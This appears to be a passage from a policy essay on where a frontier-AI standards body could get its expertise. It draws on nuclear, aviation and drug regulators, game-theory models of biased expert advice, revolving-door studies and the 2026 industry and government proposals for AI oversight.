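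Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows whether the NSA had already found these weaknesses. The security researcher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, suspects that it may have, in which case it had again left the public exposed to keep an advantage. If not, private companies had overtaken one of the strongest bodies of state-born expertise in the world, using models built for other purposes. In either case, a civilian standards committee would have had little information to work with. NIST, which is responsible for civilian standards, named no affected algorithms in its statement of 3 December, and outside cryptographers tried to guess them from the NSA's advice.

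The NSA's knowledge of codes gives it an unusual ability to judge what the companies have found. VandeHei goes further and calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the most advanced models, but CAISI's published comparisons suggest that this claim is too strong.

### How the United Arab Emirates built a nuclear regulator

The United Arab Emirates set out its nuclear policy in April 2008. It created the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation in 2009, and that December it ordered four 1,400-megawatt reactors from a South Korean group for about $20 billion. Hardly anyone in the country had regulated a reactor, so the government hired people who had. The regulator's first director general, William Travers, had been the top staff official at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. His successor, Christer Viktorsson, had worked for the Swedish regulator and the IAEA. Other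 specialists came from several countries, and consulting firms helped the regulator with its reviews.

The choice of design also made the work easier, because South Korean regulators had already approved construction of the same type of reactor at Shin-Kori. The Emirati staff could start from the Korean safety evaluation and concentrate on what differed at their own site, such as warmer seawater and blowing sand. They received the application to build the first two reactors in December 2010 and approved it in July 2012.

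Borrowing another country's review has risks. The UAE approved construction before anyone had operated a reactor of this design. The first, Shin-Kori 3, did not supply electricity until 2016. In 2013 South Korean investigators found that suppliers had faked safety certificates for reactor parts, and the builders had to replace cables at Shin-Kori. A new regulator needs people who can question the original review.

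The Emirati regulator carried out about 185 inspections and made some 2,000 requests for further information before it let the first reactor operate in February 2020, nearly three years after the original target date for starting it up. By then more than 60 percent of the regulator's staff were Emirati. All four reactors were in commercial operation by September 2024, and they can supply about a quarter of the country's electricity.

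The UAE therefore went from a policy paper to an operating licence in 12 years, less than half the time between NACA's founding and its flying-qualities requirements. It could do so because other governments had spent decades training people like Travers, who had made his career in a public agency rather than at the company that wanted the licence. A country that tried to copy this for frontier AI could recruit a few people from universities and the existing government institutes, but most people who have built the largest models work at the companies that make them.

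### What these regulators had that AI regulators lack

The FDA and the Emirati regulator could demand information because companies needed their approval to proceed. Cryptography needed less compulsion because anyone can test a published algorithm by attacking it. Governments mostly lack both advantages with frontier AI. The leading companies keep the details of their best models secret, and government testing has largely depended on their consent. However, the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the Trump administration has rejected or pulled back several. But a secret review does little to help an international committee unless the agency can share what it learns.

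Experts in each field could also have a good career outside the companies, in a hospital, university or public agency. AI experts have weaker options outside companies, although universities have recently been attracting more new specialists.

The technology in these cases was also stable enough for governments to learn about it. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, and a reactor design lasts for decades. Controlled trials work for nearly all drugs, so FDA reviewers' experience remains useful even though new drugs arrive every year. AI testers have no method that durable, because new models can become too capable for a test within months, as happened with AISI's simulated networks. Even cryptography may now be less stable if AI keeps finding weaknesses that people missed for decades.

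Hand-picked cases like these can suggest causes but can't show how much each cause matters. The FDA controls entry to the world's most valuable drug market, and the UAE could afford to hire almost anyone it wanted. Most countries, like the US, require companies to apply before selling a new medicine, but the World Health Organization has estimated that only about 30 percent of countries have a well-functioning medicines regulator.

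## Models and statistical studies of experts who have a stake

Boeing's engineers knew more about the 737 MAX than the FAA did, and their employer stood to gain from quick approval. Economists have built mathematical models of how much a listener can learn from an expert with a stake in the decision. They have also followed officials who move between government and industry to see whether the officials go easy on possible employers.

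### Why exact advice is not believable

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model. An expert who knows the truth advises a listener, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The expert can say anything without penalty, and the listener cannot check it.

Suppose a committee must decide how good at hacking an AI model can be before its developer has to add safeguards. The right threshold is between 0 and 1, and the committee initially considers every value equally likely. A company knows the right threshold but wants the committee to set one that is higher by b. Both sides know b, the company's bias.

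If b is 0.05 and the right threshold is 0.40, a company that expected the committee to believe it would say 0.45. The committee would learn to subtract 0.05, so the company would say 0.50, and soon its numbers would carry no information. Crawford and Sobel proved that the company can still send believable messages if they are coarse, such as "low", "middle" or "high". To exaggerate, it would then have to claim the next range up, which might push the decision higher than even the company wants. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof, but the theorem was correct.

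With b = 0.05, the company can credibly send three messages: "low" (0 to 0.13), "middle" (0.13 to 0.47) and "high" (0.47 to 1). The committee picks the midpoint of the range the company reports, so "low" leads to a threshold of about 0.07 and "middle" to 0.30. If the right value is 0.13, the company would like 0.18, which is about equally far from both thresholds, so it gains nothing by lying. Each range is wider than the one below it by 4b, or 0.2. High claims are the vaguest because the company would most like to make them.

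The company can use N different messages only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The committee's average squared error is then

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first part is the error that would remain if the ranges were equal, and the second is the extra error because bias makes them unequal. With no advice, N is 1 and the error is 1/12, or 0.083. With b = 0.05 and three messages, it is

1/108 + 0.0025 × 8/3 ≈ 0.016

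The typical mistake, which is the square root of this error, falls from 0.29 to 0.13. If b is 0.25, not even two messages are believable, because 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.25 is exactly 1. The company's advice is then worthless and the error stays at 0.083, although the company knows the right answer.

These figures assume that the two sides use as many messages as they can. In the model, it is also always possible that the company talks and the committee ignores it. Economists usually set that outcome aside because, with this kind of error, both the expert and the listener do better when the advice is more informative (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on game theory).

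### Adding a government test

Now suppose a government institute runs a rough test that shows whether the right threshold is in the lower or upper half of the range, and publishes the result before the company speaks. The remaining range is half as long, so the same bias is twice as large in proportion to it. The error becomes

¼ × [1/(12N²) + (2b)²(N² − 1)/3]

where N is now the number of messages the company can use within one half. With b = 0.05 there are two, and the error falls to about 0.008. With b = 0.25 the company still cannot say anything believable, but the test alone reduces the error to 0.021. The same calculation for other biases gives:

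| Company's bias (b) | Error with advice only | Error with advice and test | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0077 | 0.0082 |
| 0.10 | 0.0308 | 0.0152 | 0.0156 |
| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0208 | 0.0625 |

A rough independent test therefore helps most when the company is least trustworthy. It removes about half the error when the company's bias is 0.10 or less, and three-quarters when the company is too biased for its advice to be useful. This is encouraging for governments that can run some tests but know little about the systems, because a test can be valuable even if it is much less precise than the company's knowledge.

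However, the test does not fully substitute for a company whose interests are close to the committee's. The error is 0.021 with the test when the company's bias is 0.25, but only 0.016 without any test when the bias is 0.05.

It also matters that the company knows the test result. *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) gives an example in which a decision maker does worse with a test whose result the expert can't see than with no test. The truth is 0, ½ or 1 with equal probability, and the expert's bias is ⅓. Without a test, the expert can credibly reveal whether the truth is 0, which leaves an error of 1/24, or about 0.042. With a private test that is right 70 percent of the time, the expert expects the result to pull her decision back towards the truth. He can therefore exaggerate at less risk, so she can no longer believe anything he says, and her error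 rises to 6/85, or about 0.071.

This does not happen with every private test. Moreno de Barreda describes a model by Lai (2014) in which the decision maker privately knows whether the truth is above or below some cutoff. The expert says less than he otherwise would, but the decision maker still gains on average. A government that keeps its tests secret should therefore at least consider how the secrecy will affect what companies tell it. The classified benchmark that President Trump ordered in June 2026 could affect what companies tell the government if they know it exists but not how their models scored.

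### Letting the company decide, within a limit

The committee could also let the company choose the threshold itself, up to a maximum. Wolitzky gives the best such limit in this model as 1 − b, for any bias below one half. The company then gets exactly what it wants unless it wants more than the limit, and the average error works out as

b² − 4b³/3

With b = 0.05 the error is 0.0023, less than a third of the error with both advice and a test. The committee accepts a small, steady bias in exchange for using everything the company knows. With b = 0.25 the error is 0.042, twice the error with the test.

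This is a formal argument for aviation's use of designees. Delegation works very well when the company wants almost the same thing as the public. But the regulator must know how large the company's bias is and keep its promise not to interfere below the limit. The bias can grow, for example when the company is rushing to certify an aircraft, and a regulator that has stopped checking may not notice.

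### Asking more than one company

In *A model of expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001), a decision maker consults two experts in turn. Consulting the second never helps if both want the decision to be too high, but always helps if one wants it too high and the other too low. The decision maker may learn the whole truth if the experts can rebut each other in a longer debate.

That last result is fragile. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, looked for outcomes that would hold even if the experts might have observed the truth imperfectly, and found that the decision maker could then learn only part of the truth. Experts with small and opposite biases were still the best ones to consult. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise*, which uses a different set-up, finds instead that the decision maker prefers experts with equal biases to experts with opposite ones. It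 also finds that a second expert can help even if he is just as biased as the first. How a committee should choose its advisers therefore depends partly on how it will use their advice.

Most committees must settle several questions, which can make biased experts more useful. Suppose one company cares only about the threshold for hacking ability, and another cares only about how long government testers have a model before its release. The committee can ask each company about the question that matters to the other, so neither has a reason to lie. Wolitzky attributes the general result to Battaglini, who proved that two experts can reveal everything if there are at least two questions and the experts' biases point in different directions.

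Ambrus and Takahashi later showed that this can fail if some combinations of answers are impossible. For example, if the committee could not impose both a strict threshold and a long testing period, a company could influence the question it cared about by slanting its answer to the other. Wolitzky regards full revelation as an extreme result, and thinks that several experts would more realistically reveal only part of what they know.

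AI companies compete for customers, but nearly all of them would save money if the threshold were higher or the testing period shorter. A second company may therefore add little to what the first told the committee about how strict the safety rules should be.

AI companies have more to disagree about when a rule would hurt some of them more than others. A limit on publishing model weights would hurt a company like Moonshot, which publishes its weights, much more than OpenAI or Anthropic, which might even gain from it. Google could bear a large fixed cost of compliance more easily than a start-up could. A company that already has strong safeguards may want the rules to require them, because its competitors would then have to pay for them too. A committee could learn a good deal about such rules by letting the companies criticise each other's claims.

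ICAO's observers have a wider range of interests. Pilots, for example, have a stake in finding faults that a manufacturer would rather ignore. An AI committee could consult banks, hospitals and insurers, which lose money when somebody uses a model to attack them or their customers. But few of these organisations know much about how AI models work.

In all these models, experts can only talk, but a company on a real committee can also produce evidence. Wolitzky contrasts these models with models of verifiable information, in which an expert can withhold a document but cannot forge one. If a committee knows a document exists, it can ask why it hasn't seen the document, and an agency with the FDA's powers can demand it. Most of the talk-only models also assume that the listener knows how biased the expert is, but the committee that let the NSA edit its random-number standard probably thought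 the agency's bias was small.

### Officials who change jobs

The revolving door is the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it regulates. Regulators need people who understand the industry, and companies want people who understand the rules. The danger is that officials will favour past or future employers, but they may instead work harder to impress employers with their skill.

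The strongest evidence of bias comes from patents. The US Patent and Trademark Office sends each application to a small technical unit, which assigns it more or less at random to an examiner. Many examiners later join law firms that file applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann 2018, revised 2024) links about 1.02 million applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who decided them and the firms that later hired some of those examiners. With these links, Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare how one examiner treated different firms and how different examiners treated the same firm.

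Patent examiners' grant rate was 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points higher for their future employers than for other firms, a relative increase of 12.6 to 17.6 percent. The overall grant rate was 63 percent. Later patents cited the ones granted to future employers 21 to 27 percent less often, which suggests these patents were weaker.

Tabakovic and Wollmann tested in several ways whether examiners had simply joined firms they had come to admire because those firms happened to send them good applications. Examiners were also lenient towards firms in the same postcode as their future employer, which might have hired them but did not. With the fullest set of controls, the difference was 5.0 percentage points. Examiners who later left for law firms also favoured firms near their old university, where they were more likely to look for work, while examiners who stayed at the office did not. The effect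 was weaker during recessions, when firms were hiring few examiners.

Regulatory capture does not require a corrupt bargain. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023) point out in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* that an official only has to notice how companies treated his predecessors. A rule against bribery, or protection for whistleblowers, does little about an unspoken understanding.

The best evidence on the other side comes from a study of securities lawyers. In *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) studied 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007, and 31 percent of the lawyers later left for private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether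 the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

SEC lawyers who left for firms that specialised in defending clients against the agency had been tougher than their colleagues. Compared with the middle of the study's scale of specialisation, the 75th percentile was associated with 28 percent higher damages and with increases in the likelihood of criminal proceedings (6.8 percent) and of a charge against the chief executive (7.4 percent). The results held when the study took account of education, experience and the likelihood of leaving, which counts against the explanation that specialist firms simply hired the ablest lawyers.

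The study also found some signs of favouritism. On a few of the measures, lawyers bound for specialist firms were more lenient if they worked in Washington, close to the SEC's senior officials, or if their future firm already employed many former SEC staff. The study could not include cases that the SEC had investigated and dropped, where leniency would be easiest to hide.

The patent and SEC results are compatible. Tabakovic and Wollmann looked for favours to particular firms, while deHaan and colleagues mainly asked whether people who left were tougher in general. An official could be strict with most companies and still go easy on one. The incentives also differ. An SEC lawyer shows skill by winning a hard case, whereas an examiner who refuses a firm's application denies the firm's client a patent.

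### Bank regulators and newer studies

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used online CVs to trace the careers of more than 35,000 current and former American bank regulators. People moved in both directions between regulators and industry more often when enforcement was intense. If officials were trading leniency for jobs, more should have left for industry when enforcement was gentle. Lucca and colleagues concluded that banks were paying for what regulators had learned.

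This evidence is less direct than the patent study's, because it compares periods and states rather than individual decisions. Banks in trouble may need former regulators regardless of what those people did in office. The study also found that regulators were serving for shorter periods, especially the better educated. The economist Cochrane (2014) noted on his blog that about 10 percent of the people in the study moved between regulator and industry each year.

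A bank that hires a former regulator may use that person to manage risk better or to influence old colleagues. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) followed financial firms that hired from six American bodies, including the Federal Reserve and the SEC, between 2001 and 2015. In the quarter after a hire, the firm's measured risk fell and it did more to manage risk, especially if the new executive came from an agency that had directly supervised such risks. Unregulated firms showed no such change.

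Shive and Forster found that share prices rose by an average of 0.6 percent relative to the industry on the day one of these appointments was announced, and by 0.8 percent when the appointment was to the board or one of the top three executive posts. The rise could reflect either skill or influence, but the fall in risk is easier to explain by skill. A firm may also have hired a former regulator because it had already decided to become more cautious.

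Newer studies look beyond finance. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that senior officials across the US government who moved between government and industry oversaw more rules, and more complicated ones, than other officials did. They also took more enforcement actions. *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* found that companies appointed 10.3 to 28.9 percent more former regulators, relative to the average, after the regulation they faced increased by one standard deviation. Both results suggest that companies value knowledge of the rules.

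However, more regulation is not always better. Chicago Booth Review's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* (2014) describes the theory that officials have an incentive to write sophisticated rules because companies will later pay for help understanding them. On a standards committee, an official with this incentive might push for a complicated test where a simple one would do.

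Zheng's *The revolving door* reviews the literature and finds that much of it shows either no clear capture or that officials who expect to leave are more aggressive. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) adds that the conclusion can differ from one agency to another. These studies therefore do not provide a single figure for bias that could be applied to AI.

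### What carries over to AI institutes

The closest evidence on specialists whom AI institutes recruit from companies comes from a small part of the SEC study. In a sample of 195 lawyer-case pairings, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between lawyers who had come from private law firms and the rest. This is mildly reassuring, but a sample of that size could miss a moderate bias. The lawyers' former firms also represented many companies, whereas someone who joins CAISI from OpenAI may go on to test OpenAI's own models and may have friends there.

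The patent results may apply more strongly to people who expect to leave an AI institute. Patent examiners can choose among many law firms, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a tester will often test a possible employer's product. The "tours of duty" that the White House science adviser wants for CAISI would bring in specialists who expect to return to industry soon, much as many patent examiners leave after a few years.

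Testers' work is in some ways more like the SEC lawyers', though. A tester who breaks through a company's safeguards has shown a skill the company would want to hire, so ambition may make him try harder. He also has less room for quiet favours than a patent examiner if a team runs the test and publishes the success rate, though he has more when deciding what to test, how long to keep trying and how to describe an ambiguous result.

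Writing standards is a different job again, and the statistics are much less informative about it. deHaan and colleagues say that they did not study rule-making. *Revolving Doors in International Financial Governance* comes closer, because it traces the careers of people who helped develop Basel II, the rules for banks written by an international committee of supervisors. It argues that people who have worked in both regulation and finance can supply a wider range of skills, which are most in demand when the issues are complex. But career histories cannot show whether these people weakened the rules.

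A government could respond by forbidding its testers to join AI companies for a year or two after they leave. Tabakovic and Wollmann warn against using their results to justify such a ban, because it might discourage talented people from taking government jobs, and the hope of a better job later may make employees work harder. A ban could hurt CAISI especially, because it has little besides that hope to offer a specialist who could earn several times as much elsewhere. It would do less harm to take a tester off a company's models once he starts discussing a job there, and to have a second team repeat the most important tests.

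## Who sits on the committees, and who would sit on the proposed ones

Studies of officials' careers can suggest whether experts are biased, but not who was in the room when a committee wrote a standard. Membership lists give part of the answer for four bodies:

| Body | Date | Size | Who chooses the members | Are their employers public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA transport safety committee | 4 November 2025 | 62 states | States nominate, the IAEA appoints | No |
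| ICAO Air Navigation Commission | 1 October 2026 | 19 people | States nominate, the ICAO Council appoints | No |
| European committee on AI standards (JTC 21) | January 2025 | 143 people | Mainly national standards bodies | Only through an outside count |
| Lead drafters of the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | 13 people | European Commission | Yes |

The IAEA and ICAO publish their own lists. The figure for JTC 21 comes from Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, and the figure for the code comes from the European Commission.

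### Nuclear and aviation committees

The IAEA's list of transport committee members is numbered to 64, but Brazil and Indonesia each appear twice, so there are 62 states. Nine of these have only corresponding members, who mostly follow the work remotely. Russia names four people, but 26 states name only one, who has to cover everything from uranium ore to spent reactor fuel.

Thirteen organisations send observers to the committee. Five represent companies, including airlines, nuclear firms and processors of tantalum, a metal whose ores are slightly radioactive. Six are public bodies such as ICAO and the European Commission. The other two are a pilots' federation and ISO, the international standards organisation.

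At ICAO, 32 of the 193 member states helped nominate the 19 commissioners. There are more nominating states than commissioners because two groups of European countries share one commissioner each. The Chicago Convention requires commissioners to have "suitable qualifications and experience in the science and practice of aeronautics", but ICAO's list gives only their names and nominating states. Commissioners need not come from a country that builds airliners. They chose Côte d'Ivoire's nominee as their second vice-president, which suggests that they respect his judgement, although regional balance may also have mattered.

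The Commission is due to grow to 21 members. According to CAPA's *ICAO Council to expand from 36 to 40 member states* (2026), the change took effect in June 2026, when Ecuador became the 128th state to ratify it. The October list still had 19 names.

Both lists are poor guides to influence, because an observer can matter more than many full members. IFATCA's *Report of the Liaison Officer to the ICAO Air Navigation Commission* (2026) gives an example. The Commission was considering a new definition of air traffic flow management, the practice of regulating flights so that controllers can handle them. The controllers' liaison officer joined the pilots' observer and a few commissioners in a small drafting group, which changed the proposal extensively.

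He still thought the new definition was flawed. It replaced "traffic volume", the number of aircraft that actually enter an area, with "traffic demand", which can be more than controllers can handle. He had his objection recorded in the minutes, and his federation repeated it when ICAO consulted states and organisations. He also chaired ICAO's panel on separation and airspace safety. He had planned to step down, but the Commission's president asked him to stay another year.

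Money limits this kind of influence. IFATCA suspended its membership of the aerodrome design panel to afford nominating someone to a group on wake turbulence. Its nominee came from the American controllers' union, most of whose members work for the FAA. So an observer from an industry body may be a public employee, which is another reason not to read the lists as a count of state and private experts.

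### AI standards committees

AI standards bodies draw much more heavily on companies. ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, share an AI subcommittee called SC 42. Its members are national standards bodies, not governments. China's is a state agency, but those of the United States and Britain are private organisations. The national bodies nominate experts, many of them company employees, who draft the text in a personal capacity. The subcommittee's first chair, Wael William Diab, was a senior director at Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, and the American standards body ran the secretariat. ISO does not publish the experts' employers, and there seems to be no reliable public count of how many work for companies.

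JTC 21 writes standards for the EU's AI Act. In January 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory reported that 55 percent of the committee's members came from companies or consultancies and 9 percent from civil society. The group opposes corporate influence, but its figures are plausible, because committee work is unpaid and companies can more easily pay employees to spend years on it. The members don't make the final decision, because national standards bodies vote on the finished text. JTC 21 deals mainly with risky uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, so its members don't necessarily know much about frontier models.

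The EU code of practice is a better test because its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models. The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts, mostly from universities and nonprofits, to lead the drafting, and more than 1,000 participants commented. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, chaired the group on technical safeguards. One of his vice-chairs, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had helped found the UK's AI institute. Companies had separate workshops with the chairs, but their employees did not lead the drafting.

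American developers have since signed the code, as OpenAI noted in its June 2026 blueprint. This shows that outsiders can write rules for frontier AI that the companies will accept. It is less clear that outsiders could have written them without the companies' earlier work, because much of the safety chapter builds on practices developers had already adopted, such as publishing a safety framework.

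Marta Ziosi, another of the vice-chairs, later co-wrote *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025), which found significant ambiguity about what to standardise for advanced AI, when to do it and who should do it. The 2026 proposals mostly addressed who should do it.

### Where a new body would get its knowledge

In the summer of 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI each called for a new system of standards for frontier models, but they made different assumptions about who could learn to test the models.

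Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation that US brokers fund and a federal agency supervises. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and would also help design the tests. Later the body would write its own held-out tests, which companies could not see and so could not train models to pass. Federal agencies and national laboratories would help with national security tests.

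Hassabis's plan relies on later investment to make up for the expertise having begun in private companies. NACA developed its flying-qualities requirements in a similar way, but that took decades, whereas Hassabis wants to update the tests about every three months at first. He gave no date by which the body must stop relying on the companies' help, so the first stage could last for years.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block or reverse a model's release. Tests would be compulsory for models above a computing threshold and would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other dangers arrive sooner. The testers could work for a public agency or for private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.

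Amodei bases his proposal on the FAA, but his testers would be more independent than the Boeing employees who handled most of the certification tasks on the 737 MAX. The officials who decide whether to block a model would still need enough expertise to tell a good report from a bad one. This would be hardest for reports on loss of control and automated research, where government institutes have the least knowledge of their own.

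OpenAI would build up CAISI's expertise before giving it new duties. It wants CAISI to have access to classified computers and the flexible hiring rules that the government used for its semiconductor programme. CAISI would also certify private assessors and give grants to new ones. Building expertise first is sensible, because a regulator that must test every new model without enough staff will soon depend on the companies for help.

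The plan is weaker on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI calls this potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade and says policymakers cannot yet measure it reliably. Developers would send CAISI "appropriate" measurements of their own progress, and certified outsiders would check these using methods CAISI had developed with the companies and others. Even if CAISI became very good at testing finished models, it might still have to trust developers about what was happening inside their laboratories.

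*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group outside the industry, would leave the standards to the regulator. The regulator would draw on industry practice, the government's own technical analysis and independent research. The government could also use emergency powers against an imminent threat that the standards did not cover, subject to prompt court review.

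This would give companies less control over the text, but officials would have to decide which evidence to believe when the three kinds conflicted. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants standards never to fall below a level already set. That would stop companies from lobbying to weaken them, but early standards are often wrong. A frontier AI regulator might need to drop a useless test, as NACA dropped its phugoid requirement.

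### A standards body without the government

In July, the White House considered a plan based on FINRA that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then began working on their own version. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

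Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the administration.

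The Chinese journalist 李 gave a more detailed account of the same report in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. 李 wrote that the White House had told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more. The new body would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors and spell out how companies should keep the voluntary promises they had made.

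Several people the companies considered for its leadership had worked in government, including Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Sriram Krishnan, who advised President Trump on AI; and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. One possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The companies had not yet approached everyone on the list. The companies already have plenty of engineers, so they may want former officials mainly for their credibility and understanding of how governments work.

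The working group had not decided whether the new body should test models itself. 李 reported that some members thought CAISI lacked the resources for the growing amount of testing and wanted the new body to add to CAISI's work. This could help CAISI if the two bodies shared methods and results. But government testers gain tacit knowledge by running tests, and they would get less practice if a better-funded private body took over the hardest tests. The companies do not appear to have launched the body by early December.

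### Industry's money

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy replied to Hassabis in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, nine days after he published his plan. Nguyen had been chief AI officer at the NSA, and Tabassi chief AI adviser at NIST. They thought the scarcest resource would be people who could test frontier models in a scientifically valid way, and that this expertise had increasingly moved into companies. Access was also a problem, because testers had to sign non-disclosure agreements and needed each company's permission for each new release.

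Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would separate three jobs: writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", building shared testing tools, and evaluating models. Companies could pay for the tools but not for the specifications. The three writers had in mind credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the issuers of the bonds they rated and lost much of the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

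Their plan would make it harder for companies to buy a weak standard, but it would do less to reduce dependence on companies' knowledge. A specialist on a public salary may still have to ask a company's engineers how a dangerous behaviour arises in training. The specifications would also need generous public or charitable funding, and CAISI's budget suggests that Congress may not provide it. Money would not solve everything because, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, there is no settled science of testing frontier models.

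Thomas, who proposed a FINRA for AI in April, would accept industry's money but make it hard for any one company to use it as leverage. The funds would come from a levy on companies that provide computing power, who would pass the cost on to their customers. He gives no rate, but even a tiny one would raise a lot. If Anthropic kept up its recent spending on computing and infrastructure, nearly $10 billion a quarter, a levy of 0.1 percent on that alone would raise

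$10 billion × 4 × 0.001 = $40 million

a year, which is four times CAISI's maximum appropriation.

Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three, and a new governor would need majority support from both groups. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry. Companies would also lend specialists to the committees that draft the rules. These specialists would have recent experience building models, but they would expect to return to their employers, much like the patent examiners who hoped to join law firms.

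A government supervisor, built around CAISI's model testers, would have to approve every rule. It could also tell the self-regulatory body to propose a rule by a deadline, and write its own if the response was inadequate. Thomas relies on this threat to keep the body writing rules after the first set. But the threat works only if the supervisor can write a competent rule. If the private body had hired most of the best testers, officials might understand its methods no better than the FAA understood Boeing's flight-control software.

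### What the proposers stand to gain

Most of these proposals come from interested parties. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that OpenAI published its blueprint the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* said the three chief executives agreed on much of the remedy and that their companies already had the lawyers and technical staff for a complicated certification process. Start-ups and open-source developers would find such a process much harder.

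The agreement between the three men is weaker evidence than it may seem because, in models of expert advice, a second expert with the same interests may add little. Amodei's proposal is more persuasive in one respect, because he is asking for a power the government could use to block Anthropic's own models, and a company that only wanted to look responsible could have asked for less. Anthropic might still gain if the rules burden its competitors more.

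The critics also have interests. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He wants to know who will write the rules and whom they will protect, and he has good reason to ask because his company competes with theirs. Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the new authority's first round of assessments, but its standards could apply to them later, and they would then have to meet tests their competitors had designed.

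### From an American body to an international one

Altman went further than the other two in proposing an international body. He suggested a US-led forum of government representatives, independent technical experts and others, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The forum would set standards, analyse AI models' capabilities and risks, and give access to the technology to countries and companies that followed the rules. He named the IAEA and global rules for aviation safety and finance as models for it.

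The IAEA's founders could offer other countries nuclear knowledge and materials that governments controlled. In Altman's forum, governments would offer access to models that belong to companies, including his own. A company could undermine the bargain by raising its prices or withdrawing a model, unless the law prevented it. The forum would also need many independent technical experts, who are scarce outside the companies. SiliconANGLE pointed out that inspectors can examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, while developers train frontier models in data centres that outsiders can hardly see into.

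Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had discussed common standards with the leaders of the G7 countries in France that June. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) urged governments to accept the idea but add officials and civil society to the process. Brookings, a think tank that receives money from Google and Meta, also wanted the standards to cover competition, for example by giving other developers access to computing power. It cited Basel III, an international agreement on banks' capital that national regulators put into effect, as an example of how to enforce them. A government without AI expertise could similarly use its legal authority to enforce a standard, though it would still have to trust whoever wrote it.

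On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier AI before release, involving outside experts with enough access to judge the risks. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they also asked UN members to consider a new international body to set standards and check compliance. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore.

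The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Developers in those four countries released 82 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, and AISI and CAISI both belong to non-signatories. The signatories seem to have understood the problem, since they also asked for countries in every region to have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluations. A committee of signatories alone would have plenty of legal authority but far less experience of testing frontier models.

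Government institutes could supply some of that experience. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, argued that they were particularly well placed to help write standards because they combined technical staff with a government's authority to work abroad. She compared three possible groups: the signatories of the Seoul Declaration (a 2024 agreement among ten mostly rich democracies and the EU), one that included both the United States and China, and one open to all countries. The institutes had then published little to support her argument. AISI's and CAISI's later tests support it for cybersecurity, but most countries still have nothing comparable.

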